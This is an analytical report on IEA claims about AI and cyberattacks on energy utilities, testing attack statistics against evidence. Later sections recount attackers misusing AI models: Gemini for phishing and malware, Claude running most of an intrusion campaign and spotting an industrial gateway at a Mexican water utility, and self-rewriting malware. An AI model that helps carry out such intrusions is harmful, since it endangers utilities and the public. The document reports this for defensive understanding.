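# Fatih Birol and the International Energy Agency on AI, cyberattacks and the security of energy systems

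## What Birol and the IEA say about AI and cyberattacks on energy

Fatih Birol is the executive director of the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris that advises its member countries on energy. In April 2025 the agency published a special report on energy and artificial intelligence. Most of the report covers AI's electricity use and how AI could help run energy systems and develop new energy technology. In the executive summary, the agency also says that cyberattacks on energy utilities (companies that supply electricity, gas or water) tripled in four years, that AI made these attacks more sophisticated, and that AI is becoming a critical tool for defending against them.

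Birol, a Turkish economist, joined the IEA in 1995 as a junior analyst, rose to chief economist and took charge in 2015. His official IEA biography, *Fatih Birol*, credits him with expanding the agency's idea of energy security beyond oil to include electricity, natural gas, renewables and critical minerals. This helps explain why the agency writes about hackers, since an organisation concerned with power grids has more reason to study them than one concerned mainly with oil supplies.

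Governments founded the IEA in 1974, after the 1973 oil shock, and it now has 32 member countries. Its influence comes from its data and forecasts and from its ability to bring energy ministers together. It does not regulate utilities or investigate cyber intrusions. Its permanent staff, the Secretariat, writes its reports, and the one on AI carries a notice that it reflects the Secretariat's views and not necessarily those of individual members.

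The IEA published *Energy and AI* on 10 April 2025. Thomas Spencer and Siddharth Singh were its lead authors, and Laura Cozzi directed the work. Its main figures are about data centres, which used around 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's consumption, and which the agency expects to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. The report is more than 270 pages long but covers cyberattacks only in a short passage in the executive summary, an item in a list of AI applications, and a box with one chart.

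### Office systems, control systems and the attack surface

Operational technology (OT) is the equipment that runs physical processes. For example, when a branch falls on a power line, a controller at the nearest substation senses the fault and opens a breaker to cut the current. Both the controller and the breaker are OT. The World Economic Forum's *Powering cyber resilience in the energy sector* (2025) uses the term for the systems that extract, refine, produce and distribute energy, and says companies increasingly manage them through digital controls on connected networks.

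Meanwhile the utility's customer database identifies the households on that line and sends them a text message. The database is information technology (IT), as are the email, billing and other office systems. The distinction matters because an intruder in the OT may be able to cut off the street's power, while one in the IT may steal customer records.

Now a technician from the company that made the controller logs in from another city to check it, which saves a day's drive but also gives attackers a way in. They could also get in through the staff email accounts, the texting service, or the link that carries fault data from the substation to the customer database. The attack surface is all the points where an outsider could try to enter. An old breaker that a worker could open only by hand had no digital attack surface, so anyone who wanted to misuse it had to go there.

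### The IEA's argument

The IEA first argues that, AI aside, energy systems have become more vulnerable as they have become more electrified, digital and connected. This is presumably because a blackout stops more of daily life when heating, cars and factories all run on electricity. Sensors and remote controls that replace visits by engineers also give attackers more ways in, and trouble in one network can spread to others connected to it.

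In Box 5.1 of the report, subtitled "A two-way street", the IEA says the risk of cyberattacks is increased by legacy IT, automation, cloud computing, and outside vendors whose own systems may not be secure. Utilities keep equipment for decades, and old software often no longer receives security fixes. Cloud computing puts a utility's data and programs on another company's machines. Attackers can also get into a well-defended utility through a poorly defended vendor that has a login to its systems.

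The IEA gives three examples of energy systems' exposure to cyberattacks. An attack in Ukraine in 2015 blacked out 225,000 people, the first known attack of its kind. The IEA cites an Indian press report for a malware attack that it says led to blackouts in Mumbai in 2020. In 2021 a ransom attack disrupted an American pipeline system that supplies 40-45% of the fuel in the eastern United States. These cases have no bearing on AI. All three happened before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images on request) to a mass public, and the IEA does not attribute any of them to AI.

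The IEA describes AI as a "force multiplier in both directions". "Force multiplier" is a military term for something that lets the same number of people do more. The agency says attackers can use AI tools to automate attacks and avoid detection, and it cites Google for documented cases of intruders using generative AI to research their targets and write malicious scripts. Defenders can use software that spots threats in real time, responds automatically and catches fraudulent emails. The agency does not estimate how much either side gains, or say which gains more.

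AI can also raise the risk without any attacker using it. The IEA observes in the same chapter that the digitalisation and connectivity that make AI usable in the energy sector can create new security problems. The agency nevertheless wants utilities to connect more equipment, and estimates that remote sensors and AI-based management could free up to 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity without new lines. Remote sensors also add to the attack surface, however, and the IEA does not weigh that risk against the extra capacity in the report. It lists digital and physical security concerns among the barriers to energy companies' adoption of AI, and remarks that these "often trump potential efficiency gains".

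### How the summary changes the wording

The executive summary condenses the argument into two sentences (pp. 17–18). The IEA states that attacks on utilities tripled in four years and "have become more sophisticated because of AI", then describes AI as "becoming a critical tool to defend against them". These claims differ slightly from those in Box 5.1.

The claim that cyberattacks tripled changes least between the box and the summary. According to the box, a typical gas and electricity utility faced more than 1,500 attacks a week in 2024, three times as many as four years earlier, based on counts from the security company Check Point. The summary keeps the ratio but omits the weekly count and the reference to a typical utility.

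The claim about sophistication changes most. According to the box, attackers *can* exploit AI tools, which give them the means for sophisticated attacks, and some have demonstrably tried. According to the summary, attacks on utilities have already become more sophisticated because of AI. The box lacks two things needed to support this much stronger claim: a measure of how sophisticated the attacks were before and after, and a way to separate the effect of AI from other changes in those years, such as better-organised criminal groups or a war in Europe.

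On defence, the IEA recommends in the box that the sector deploy AI-enabled security systems, arguing that this is critical to staying resilient. The summary instead describes what utilities are doing, and says AI is already becoming critical.

Some of this comes from condensing a long report to six pages, but the problem seems to recur in this passage. In the next sentence of the summary, the IEA credits satellites and sensors that use AI with spotting incidents at vital energy sites 500 times faster than older methods on the ground, and links to a World Meteorological Organization article about detecting wildfires. Wildfires can threaten power lines, but they are only one kind of incident.

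### Birol in his own voice

Birol's foreword to *Energy and AI* does not mention cyberattacks. He writes about finding the right mix of energy sources for data centres, investing in grids, and getting governments, technology companies and the energy industry to talk to each other. He suggests that AI could be "an incredibly powerful tool for the energy sector", and his examples are exploration, production, maintenance, safety and the better use of existing power lines. He mentions energy security once, in a list of subjects the analysis covers.

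Birol made a similar point two months earlier, at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. According to the IEA, he told around 300 leaders that the AI revolution depends on stronger coordination over its energy needs.

Birol's clearest statement on cyberattacks comes from a roundtable on resilient energy infrastructure at the IEA's headquarters, described in an undated account by the agency. He said energy systems face "a growing array of risks – from geopolitical tensions and cyberattacks to natural hazards" and that strengthening infrastructure "is not optional". He does not mention AI in the quoted remarks. The figures in the account are about weather: nearly 300 extreme weather events disrupted energy infrastructure in 2023, affecting more than 290 million households. The account includes no count of disruptions caused by cyberattacks to compare with the weekly attacks in Box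 5.1.

Birol discusses AI in the foreword and cyberattacks at the roundtable, but he doesn't connect the two subjects in either. He praises the team behind the analysis in the foreword and, as head of the agency, is responsible for the three claims. But the sentence about AI making attacks more sophisticated is the Secretariat's, and quoting it as Birol's would be a mistake.

In 2026 Birol had a more urgent subject, the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, which is the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf. His talk that year at Chatham House, the London policy institute, took its title from the crisis.

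### From 2020 to December 2026

The agency's work on cyber risk began with electricity. In 2020 it published *Power Systems in Transition*, on the security of power supply, and in 2021 a report on the cyber resilience of electricity systems. Box 5.1 cites IEA work from 2020 for the Ukrainian blackout and from 2021 for the list of weak points, which range from legacy IT to insecure vendors. The 2025 report adds the comparison of attack counts up to 2024 and the argument about AI.

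Later in 2025 the agency's language became more careful. In its plan of activities on energy and AI for 2025-2026, the IEA wrote that AI "may exacerbate cybersecurity risks in the energy sector" while also providing tools for defence. It planned a special report in 2026 on AI and energy security that would cover AI and cybersecurity among other emerging issues. The agency also promised to keep monitoring the subject and perhaps to expand the analysis, "subject to the views of IEA Member countries".

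The IEA published the 2025 edition of its main annual report, the *World Energy Outlook*, in November 2025. The foreword lists data centres and AI, along with oil, gas and critical minerals, among the many areas where governments face threats, dependencies and uncertainties. Euronews (2025), covering the same edition, reported an urgent need for more resilience against weather-related threats, cyberattacks and other malicious activity.

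On 18 February 2026, at a meeting of ministers in Paris, Birol helped lead a discussion of energy security with more than 120 participants. The IEA (2026) records that they wanted electricity networks to include "digital security" and named cybersecurity threats, extreme weather and supply chain disruptions as risks for larger and more complex grids. In this account, the IEA mentions AI only as a source of demand for power.

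The IEA published *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the follow-up to *Energy and AI*, in April 2026, with the same lead authors. None of its eleven chapters is devoted to cybersecurity, and it has no foreword by Birol. Its executive summary covers cyberattacks in half a sentence, which states that AI "risks making cyberattacks easier and more powerful". The rest of that sentence is about the new vulnerabilities of a more digital energy sector.

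The newer summary omits the 2025 summary's figure for the growth in attacks and no longer mentions AI as a cyber defence. It also replaces the statement that AI has already made attacks more sophisticated with a statement of risk. Its examples of AI improving energy security are now monitoring transformers and making better use of grid capacity. The introduction recaps the 2025 report's main findings but leaves out the cyber claims.

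The IEA returns to security in its chapter on barriers to AI. Grid operators and utilities have legal duties to protect their operational technology, and the IEA explains that these duties limit both data sharing and the use of AI in real-time control systems. A utility might use an AI model to predict which transformer will fail next month but be unable or unwilling to let it operate the breakers.

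None of this is a retraction. *Key Questions* does not mention any error in the earlier claims, and may simply have had other topics to cover. The agency's newest annual report, *World Energy Outlook 2026*, had a crisis to address. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, says the report highlights the "profound uncertainty" that events in Hormuz have created.

In early December 2026 the IEA's standing web page on the subject, *Artificial intelligence*, also still carried all three 2025 claims, in nearly the same words as the executive summary. The agency had updated other parts of the page, which includes data centre figures for 2025 and a reference to the follow-up report of April 2026. But it still said there that cyberattacks had tripled "in the past four years", which in April 2025 meant 2020 to 2024. A visitor at the end of 2026 would naturally take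 it to mean 2022 to 2026, although the chart on the same page stops at 2024.

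## Whether cyberattacks on utilities have tripled

Check Point, which sells cybersecurity products, counted about three times as many weekly attacks on the average utility in 2024 (about 1,500) as in 2020 (about 500). Most of these appear to be attempts that its products blocked, and its count for all industries also roughly tripled. Researchers who list publicly reported incidents in the energy sector found fewer in 2024 than in 2022.

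### Where the figure comes from

In Box 5.1 the IEA cites Check Point's annual security report for the 2024 level and one of the IEA's own commentaries for the 2020 level. Check Point's blog post *AI the New Frontier in Safeguarding Critical Infrastructure* confirms the 2024 level. It gives an average of 1,514 attacks a week per organisation in the utilities sector from January to August 2024, 37% more than a year earlier.

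The 2020 level is harder to find. The IEA commentary, *Cybersecurity* (2023) by Marc Casanovas and Aloys Nghiem, charts weekly attacks per organisation in several industries from 2020 to 2022. It does not state the values in the text or name the data supplier, and the IEA does not offer the chart's data for download. The World Economic Forum's article about the commentary, *Is the energy sector prepared for cyber breaches?*, gives the values as 499 attacks a week rising to 1,101. A misprint puts both numbers in 2022, but the Forum also writes that attacks had doubled since 2020, so 499 must be the 2020 figure.

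The supplier was almost certainly Check Point. The IEA credits Check Point alone for the chart in Box 5.1, which covers 2020 to 2024. The numbers also suggest a single supplier. If 1,514 is 37% more than the year before, the level in 2023 was about 1,105, almost the same as the 1,101 for 2022. Two companies with different products and customers would be unlikely to match that closely.

The figures did triple, since 1,514 divided by 499 is 3.03. But the IEA's wording is imprecise. It refers to a "typical" gas or electricity utility, while Check Point publishes an average, which a few heavily attacked customers can pull up. The 2023 commentary also includes water companies among the utilities. The average also varies by location. For American utilities, it was 1,162 in the first eight months of 2024, up from 689 in 2023, according to The Star's *Cyberattacks on US utilities surged 70% this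 year, says Check Point* (2024).

The caption under the IEA's chart mistakenly states that a typical energy organisation "received over 1 500 cyberattacks" in 2024. The chart's title shows that this figure is per week. At 1,500 a week, the total for the year is about 78,000, so anyone who quotes the caption alone understates the number by a factor of 52. The ratio between the two years is unaffected because the same mistake applies to both.

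### What counts as an attack

Check Point's products run on its customers' networks and devices and log whatever they recognise as hostile. The company's notes to its figures for early 2025 describe data from 150,000 networks, millions of devices and dozens of outside feeds, and refer to "attacks our solutions prevented". Infosecurity Magazine's *Corporate Cyber-Attacks Spike 50% in 2021* calls the company's 2021 figures "attempts". A utility that logs 1,500 attacks in a week may therefore have had no break-ins.

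If a criminal emails a utility's billing department a fake invoice with a malicious attachment, it is logged as an attack even if the filter deletes it before anyone opens it. If the criminal sends the same invoice to 40 employees, it could count as one attack or as 40, and Check Point doesn't say in its notes which. The choice would greatly change the number of attacks recorded, but it would change the growth rate much less, provided the company counted the same way throughout.

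Much of what these products catch has little to do with energy. Check Point Research's *2022 Security Report* (2022) lists the most common categories of attack worldwide in 2021 as botnets (networks of hijacked computers), infostealers (which copy passwords and other data) and cryptominers (which use a victim's machines to earn digital currency). Criminals usually spread all three widely, and a utility's office computers are as useful to them as anyone else's.

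A single software flaw can also raise the count. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a serious weakness in Log4j, free software used in many other programs. Attackers were soon making millions of attempts an hour to exploit it, according to Check Point's *Cyber Attacks Increased 50% Year over Year*, and the company's average for all industries reached a record 925 attacks a week that quarter. Attempts on that scale are automated. A program tries every address it can find, so a power company with no copy of Log4j could presumably still log some of them.

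Vendors' figures depend heavily on their methods. Check Point's average for utilities barely changed in 2023, while Armis reported that attacks on utilities rose by more than 200% that year, or more than tripled, according to Exponent (2024). KnowBe4 counted more than 420 million attacks on critical infrastructure between January 2023 and January 2024, or 13 a second, as reported in Security Magazine's *Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure increased by 30% in one year* (2024). All three companies sell protection against the attacks they count. Check Point presents its figure of 1,514 as further evidence of the need for AI-driven defences, which it also sells.

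Still, Check Point's log has one advantage over lists of known incidents, because the company's products record an attempt whether or not the customer reports it. The IEA acknowledged in 2023 that public information about significant incidents was limited because companies under-report them and sometimes fail to notice them. The series also appears to come from one company throughout, which is better than combining two vendors' numbers.

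More attempts can also mean more harm, even if defences work almost every time. If one logged attack in a million succeeded, an average utility would suffer a break-in about once in 39 years at the 2020 rate and about once in 13 years at the 2024 rate. That success rate is invented, and it probably wouldn't stay constant. If the extra attempts are mostly crude automated ones, the share that succeeds should fall as the total rises. But a utility still has to stop every attempt, because it can't know in advance which ones are crude.

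### The same rise in other industries

Check Point's average for all industries rose by almost exactly as much as its average for utilities. The company does not seem to have published the whole series in one place, but its yearly announcements are enough to reconstruct it. Attacks per organisation rose by 50% in 2021 and, according to Check Point, by another 38% in 2022, to 1,168 a week. In 2025 the average was 1,968, which was 18% more than in 2024 and 70% more than in 2023, according to Computer&Automation's *Check Point Cyber Security Report 2026*. Working backwards from these numbers gives the values marked "about" in the right-hand column.

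| Year | Utilities, attacks per week | All industries, attacks per week |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 499 | about 564 |
| 2022 | 1,101 | 1,168 |
| 2023 | about 1,105 | about 1,158 |
| 2024 | 1,514 (January to August) | about 1,668 |

The all-industry average grew 2.96 times from 2020 to 2024, against 3.03 times for utilities. Both series doubled by 2022, stalled in 2023 and jumped in 2024. Utilities were slightly below the average in every year shown, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 commentary's description of them as "favoured targets". Check Point ranked them fifth among sectors in 2024, but the highest-ranked sectors pull the average up. Education is the extreme case, with a count that rose from roughly 900 a week in 2020 to 4,484 in early 2025, a steeper rise than for utilities.

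This weakens the tripling as evidence for the IEA's argument that digitalisation has made energy systems more vulnerable. The argument may well be true, but smart meters and remote-controlled substations can't explain a rise that other industries shared. The cause was common to Check Point's customers in general. Criminals could have become more active, or detection could have improved, since a product that can recognise more kinds of attack will log more attacks. Dividing by the number of organisations corrects for Check Point gaining customers, but not for each customer having more devices monitored.

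Growth has been slower since then. Check Point (2026) reported a record average of 1,968 for 2025, but the figure for March 2026 was 1,995, 5% lower than a year earlier. These averages cover all industries, and the trend for utilities could have been different. In India, the energy and utilities sector ranked sixth in 2025, behind education, government and three others, according to NCN Online's *Check Point Software's 2026 Cyber Security Report Finds India Sees 3,195 Weekly*.

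The slowdown makes the outdated wording on the IEA's web page more misleading. From 2022 to 2025, the all-industry average rose by 68%. Attacks on utilities had closely followed that average, so they are unlikely to have tripled between 2022 and 2026 unless that pattern has changed.

### Timing, and a common misreading

On the day the IEA published its report, the Azerbaijani news agency APA (2025) ran the headline *IEA: Cyberattacks on energy companies triple due to AI* and repeated the claim in the story. The IEA did not claim this. Its executive summary mentions the tripling in the same sentence as the claim that attacks have become more sophisticated, but "because of AI" applies only to the sophistication. The sentence is easy to misread, and the IEA could have prevented the mistake by splitting it in two. Box 5.1 doesn't attribute the tripling to AI either.

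The timing is also evidence against APA's version. Weekly attacks on utilities rose by 1,001 between 2020 and 2024 (taking the IEA's round figure of 1,500 for 2024), and 602 of that increase, about 60%, came by 2022. ChatGPT was released only at the end of that year. Attackers had other kinds of automation before then, but not cheap, widely available chatbots that could write a convincing email or a working script. In 2023, the first full year they had such chatbots, weekly attacks on utilities stayed flat.

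The IEA gave a different explanation in its 2023 commentary, which described attacks on utilities as growing rapidly since 2018 and reaching "alarmingly high levels in 2022 following Russia's invasion of Ukraine". Check Point also linked that year's record level of attacks across all industries to the war, and pointed to smaller, more agile groups of hackers and ransomware gangs, which lock or steal a victim's files and demand payment.

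The jump in 2024, however, came after generative AI had spread, and AI may have contributed to it. Check Point described 2024 as a year in which generative AI played a growing role in attacks, and gave disinformation campaigns and deepfake videos as examples. These are not break-ins at power companies, and they don't help much to explain 400 more logged attacks a week. A flat year followed by a jump doesn't show whether AI was the cause.

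### Recorded attacks and actual incidents

The best available comparison is a worldwide list of reported incidents affecting energy infrastructure from 2022 to 2024, which University of Belgrade researchers compiled and published in *Energy Policy*. *All 2022–2024 cyberattacks on energy infrastructure at a glance*, in pv magazine, summarises the results. The researchers searched academic work and, to catch the most recent cases, "grey literature", meaning material from governments, companies and other bodies outside commercial publishing. The list covers power plants, oil and gas infrastructure, nuclear plants and district heating, so it is broader than utilities.

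It contains 119 incidents over three years. At the 2024 rate, Check Point would log that many attacks on the average utility in about 13 hours.

The two measures also moved in opposite directions. The researchers found 53 incidents in 2022, 27 in 2023 and 39 in 2024, a fall of 26% over the period, while Check Point's average for utilities rose by 38%. The tripling could still be real, because most of the rise took place between 2020 and 2022, before the list starts. The list may also be missing incidents, especially recent ones that companies have not yet disclosed. The war probably made 2022 an unusually bad year, and may have made people more willing to report attacks. But if incidents had been rising in step with logged attempts, the list should have grown.

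Most of the incidents on the list were not the kind that cause power cuts. Ransomware accounted for 51% of them and mainly led to stolen data. Of the politically motivated attacks, 47% were hacktivism (meant to discredit an opponent), 36% were espionage and only 16% were sabotage. About 36% of all the incidents hit the power sector, or about 43 worldwide in three years.

Check Point's own figures for ransomware victims also suggest that the number of attempted attacks on a sector is a poor guide to how much damage it suffers. In March 2026, energy and utilities made up 1.8% of victims, against 34.5% for business services. Education, which had the highest attack count of any sector in early 2025, made up 2.5%. These shares partly reflect how many organisations each sector has, so they do not measure the risk to any one utility.

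A count of attacks that cut off power would be more useful than any of these measures, but neither Check Point nor the Belgrade team provides one. The available evidence suggests there have been few. The Star reported that no attack had crippled an American utility as of September 2024, although experts it cited warned that a coordinated one could be devastating. The IEA commentary that supplied the low starting point for the tripling also credits US power utilities with absorbing damage and "avoiding major impacts to end users". The effects it lists from recent attacks are limited: wind farms lost their remote controls, prepaid meters stopped working properly, and customers' bank details were leaked.

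Weather causes much more disruption than cyberattacks. The Belgrade researchers found 27 cyber incidents in the whole energy sector in 2023, while the IEA reported nearly 300 disruptive weather events that year. The comparison is rough because some cyber incidents, such as the theft of a customer list, do no physical damage, so the gap in physical disruption is even wider.

More recent reports are more worrying. In August 2026, Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) cited a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days. A series of attacks on American water systems began around the same time. A single power plant case does not establish a trend, and the Belgrade list ends too early to show whether such cases are becoming more common.

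## Whether AI has made the attacks more sophisticated

The evidence did not support the IEA's claim that AI had made cyberattacks more sophisticated when the agency published it in April 2025. Its only source on attackers' use of AI was a Google report, which found that AI helped hackers do familiar work faster but did not give them new capabilities. The claim is closer to the truth now, because attackers have since used AI to run large parts of an intrusion and to look for ways into utilities' control systems. But Britain's cyber agency still describes the attacks as faster and cheaper rather than new.

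### The Google report

The IEA's executive summary states as fact that AI has made cyberattacks more sophisticated, but Box 5.1 describes this mostly as a possibility. The agency cites only one source on how attackers actually use AI, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), published about ten weeks before the IEA's report.

Google's analysts examined what known government-backed hackers typed into Gemini, the company's AI assistant. Groups from more than 20 countries had used it, and Iranian groups used it most. One Iranian group, APT42, asked for help with phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files) and for translations into fluent English. Chinese groups' requests resembled the routine work of IT administrators. Russian groups used Gemini little, mostly for coding tasks such as converting publicly available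 malware into another programming language.

Google concluded that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". AI let hackers work faster and at higher volume, but the analysts saw no sign of new capabilities. They compared its usefulness to skilled hackers with that of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, ready-made toolkits already common in attacks. Less skilled hackers could use it to learn and to build tools more quickly. Attempts to bypass Gemini's safety rules with prompts were crude and failed.

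The report is limited as evidence because Google could see only what people did with Gemini. Hackers who used another company's model, or ran one on their own machines, would not appear in it. Google also has a commercial interest in showing that its safeguards work. Still, Google described its findings as consistent with those of others in the industry, and this was the evidence the IEA chose to cite.

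The IEA also changed one of the findings slightly. Google wrote that Chinese groups used Gemini "to research how to obtain deeper access to target networks". The IEA lists obtaining deeper access among the documented uses, although Google reported only that the groups researched how to do this. The web version of the IEA's box omits the citation for the IEA's sentence, so readers there can't easily notice the difference.

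The evidence is also not about utilities. In its overview of the hackers' research on targets, Google lists military bodies, defence companies, IT providers and American intelligence staff, but no power or water companies.

Whether AI has made attacks more sophisticated depends on what "sophisticated" means, which the IEA does not explain. If it means that the average attack is better made, the claim was plausible in 2025, since a phishing email in fluent English is better than one full of mistakes. It could also mean that attackers can do things they could not do before, but Google had looked for evidence of this and had not found any.

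### Ukraine, Mumbai and the American pipeline

The three attacks in Box 5.1 predate widely available generative AI, so they are a useful baseline for what attackers could do without it.

The Ukrainian attack of December 2015 was sophisticated. Hackers got into three regional electricity companies through infected emails, stole staff passwords and spent months studying the networks. They then used the companies' own control software to open breakers at substations. American investigators counted 225,000 affected customers, which the IEA reports as 225,000 people, though a customer is often a whole household. Crews restored power within hours by driving to the substations and switching the equipment by hand.

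It is doubtful that a cyberattack caused the Mumbai blackout. The IEA cites an *India Today* report about findings by the cyber police of Maharashtra, the state that includes Mumbai. But in March 2021 India's power minister, R.K. Singh, said investigators had blamed the blackout on human error. Singh accepted that hackers had attacked parts of the Indian grid, but said these attacks did not cause the blackout. The security company Recorded Future, which had reported Chinese-linked intrusions into India's power sector, also called the link to the outage unsubstantiated. The IEA should have described the cause as disputed.

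In the pipeline case, the attackers apparently never reached the OT. In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide locked business systems at Colonial Pipeline and demanded a ransom. The company then shut down the pipeline, partly because it feared the infection would spread, and restarted it about five days later. The FBI and the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, said soon after the attack that they had no indication that the ransomware had directly affected the OT.

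An attack on office systems can therefore interrupt the energy supply if a company no longer trusts its own network. Attackers who want to choose what shuts down, and when, need to get much further into its systems.

### Why a stolen password is not a blackout

AI can help a lot if an intruder wants to black out a town and starts by targeting a billing clerk at the local electricity company. A chatbot can gather public information about the company and its staff, write a fake but believable email from a supplier, and produce a script that searches the clerk's files once the intruder is in. Each of these tasks used to take some skill and perhaps a few days.

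But the billing system doesn't control any breakers. Well-run utilities separate the office network from the control network, with only a few monitored connections between them. An intruder who gets through finds equipment whose labels and readings mean little to an outsider. To cut the town's power, the intruder has to know which breakers feed the town, what the automatic protection will do, and whether operators can send power by another route. Grid operators normally plan to maintain supply after losing any single large component, so opening one breaker may have no visible effect.

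This knowledge differs from site to site, and much of it is in engineering drawings or in the heads of the people who work there. An AI model can explain a manufacturer's manual and may be able to interpret stolen drawings, but somebody has to steal them first. Testing an attack is also hard without similar equipment. For this reason, the hackers who caused the blackout in Ukraine needed months inside the networks, and the blackout still ended the same day.

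AI therefore helps attackers most in the early stages, which are the same for utilities as for any other company. This still matters for energy, because more intruders will reach the control network if those stages become easier. There is less evidence on whether they can do anything once they get there.

### What attackers have done since 2025

Google changed its assessment within a year. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November, describes attackers' shift from using AI for productivity to deploying new kinds of malware that rely on it. Sandra Joyce, who heads the group, says that up to the January report, attackers had used Gemini mostly to save time.

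The main example is PROMPTSTEAL, malware that Russian government-backed hackers used against Ukraine. It gets its instructions from an online AI model and runs whatever comes back, whereas most malware carries its instructions with it. Google identified it in June 2025 and had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation. But the instructions themselves were ordinary commands to list the computer's hardware and copy documents.

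Another program, PROMPTFLUX, uses Gemini to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software will not recognise it. One version does this every hour. Google found the program unfinished and unable to break into a network, though the technique would be a serious advance if it worked.

Using AI also set back one Iranian group. The group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, and this disclosure helped Google disrupt the campaign.

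Also in November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's model, Claude, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80-90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Only a few of the attempts succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work.

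Later findings support this. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that in late 2025 language models had become essential to government-backed hackers for research, choosing targets and writing phishing messages. Google has also reported its first case of an attacker with a zero-day exploit that Google believes AI helped to develop. A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and finding such a flaw has usually taken considerable expertise. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit first.

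None of this was available to the IEA. Even PROMPTSTEAL came to light two months after the agency published its report.

### AI aimed at water and energy controls

The best-documented case at a utility is a January 2026 intrusion at the water and drainage company that serves Monterrey, Mexico. It was part of a campaign that also stole large amounts of data from Mexican government bodies. The security company Gambit uncovered the campaign and asked Dragos, which specialises in OT security, to study the utility. For *AI in the Breach*, Dragos examined more than 350 files from the attack, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The attackers used Claude to plan the intrusion and build tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse what they found.

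Once the attackers were inside the office network, Claude identified a gateway to the industrial equipment as a valuable target. The attackers tried to guess its password and failed. According to VPNCentral's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems*, Dragos found no evidence that the attackers reached the industrial equipment. The article adds that AI made existing industrial attack techniques faster and easier to use but created no new ones.

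Dragos promotes *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* more dramatically, calling the case "the first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment" on the download page. It is fairer to call it an attempt to get into the OT, since the login failed. The most worrying part is that Claude identified an industrial gateway within an office network as important, a job for which attackers might once have needed an OT specialist.

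In August 2026, American agencies warned that unidentified hackers were using AI-written scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers in the United States, according to *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026). Energy, water and farming businesses use such controllers to run pumps and monitor processes. The agencies called this "an active threat" and an evolution in capabilities, but they described the activity as reconnaissance and tool development, and the scripts relied on known flaws. The hackers looked for controllers that their owners had left exposed to the internet, which let them avoid much of the difficulty of crossing from the office network.

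Tests suggest that AI models could do more than attackers have so far managed with them. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes research in which Claude could help develop strategies for attacking a type of controller that water utilities use. *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls this very bad news for critical infrastructure but "not disastrous just yet". By late October, new research had found that AI was getting better at hacking such infrastructure, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026).

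The reported four-day shutdown of a British power plant in August 2026 would be a stronger case than any of these, because the hack had physical consequences. But it can't count as evidence about AI without an account of the hackers' tools like the one Dragos gave for Monterrey.

### The British and American warnings of late 2026

On 24 November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber agency, reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. It said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC also said that the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker couldn't already obtain. It attributed the rise to greater speed, scale and persistence at lower cost.

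Many of these attackers use agentic frameworks, software that lets an AI model carry out a series of hacking steps with little supervision. Security testers built them to find weaknesses in their clients' systems. The NCSC most often mentions ARTEX, which its developers released openly in July 2026. Criminals were abusing it within weeks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). The code-sharing site GitHub removed it on 8 October, but copies were already circulating. By late November, a search had found 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

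The FBI issued its own warning on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The sectors it named were government and law enforcement. Skinner also reports that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools, some of them at critical infrastructure organisations.

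The headline of Constantin (2026), *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, states what the FBI considers new. People still pick the targets and supervise, as ThreatRoundup points out. The FBI did not identify any victims or say how many there were. Its warning is good evidence that automated attacks are happening, but it does not show how many hit energy companies or how far they got.

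### New abilities or more of the same

Those who see a real change have a good argument from the NCSC itself. On 1 December, a week after describing the attacks as nothing new, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that evaluates AI. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the institute had not planted a flaw in the test network, so the models had to find their own way through. Together with Google's zero-day case, this suggests that AI can now do work that used to require experts.

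The two NCSC statements are compatible. The November statement described what criminals were doing with cheap, openly available tools, and the December one described what the best models could do in a test. The test does not show that anyone has used these abilities to attack a utility, though criminals may catch up as the abilities spread to cheaper models.

The opposing case rests on real intrusions. At Monterrey, AI helped the attackers move quickly through the office network, but a password stopped them at the edge of the OT. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, made a broader version of this argument in early November. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Horne expected an unprecedented rise in incidents, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". The danger was that attackers could now find and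 exploit long-neglected weaknesses on a huge scale. Officials had not yet seen exploitation rise as fast as the discovery of flaws.

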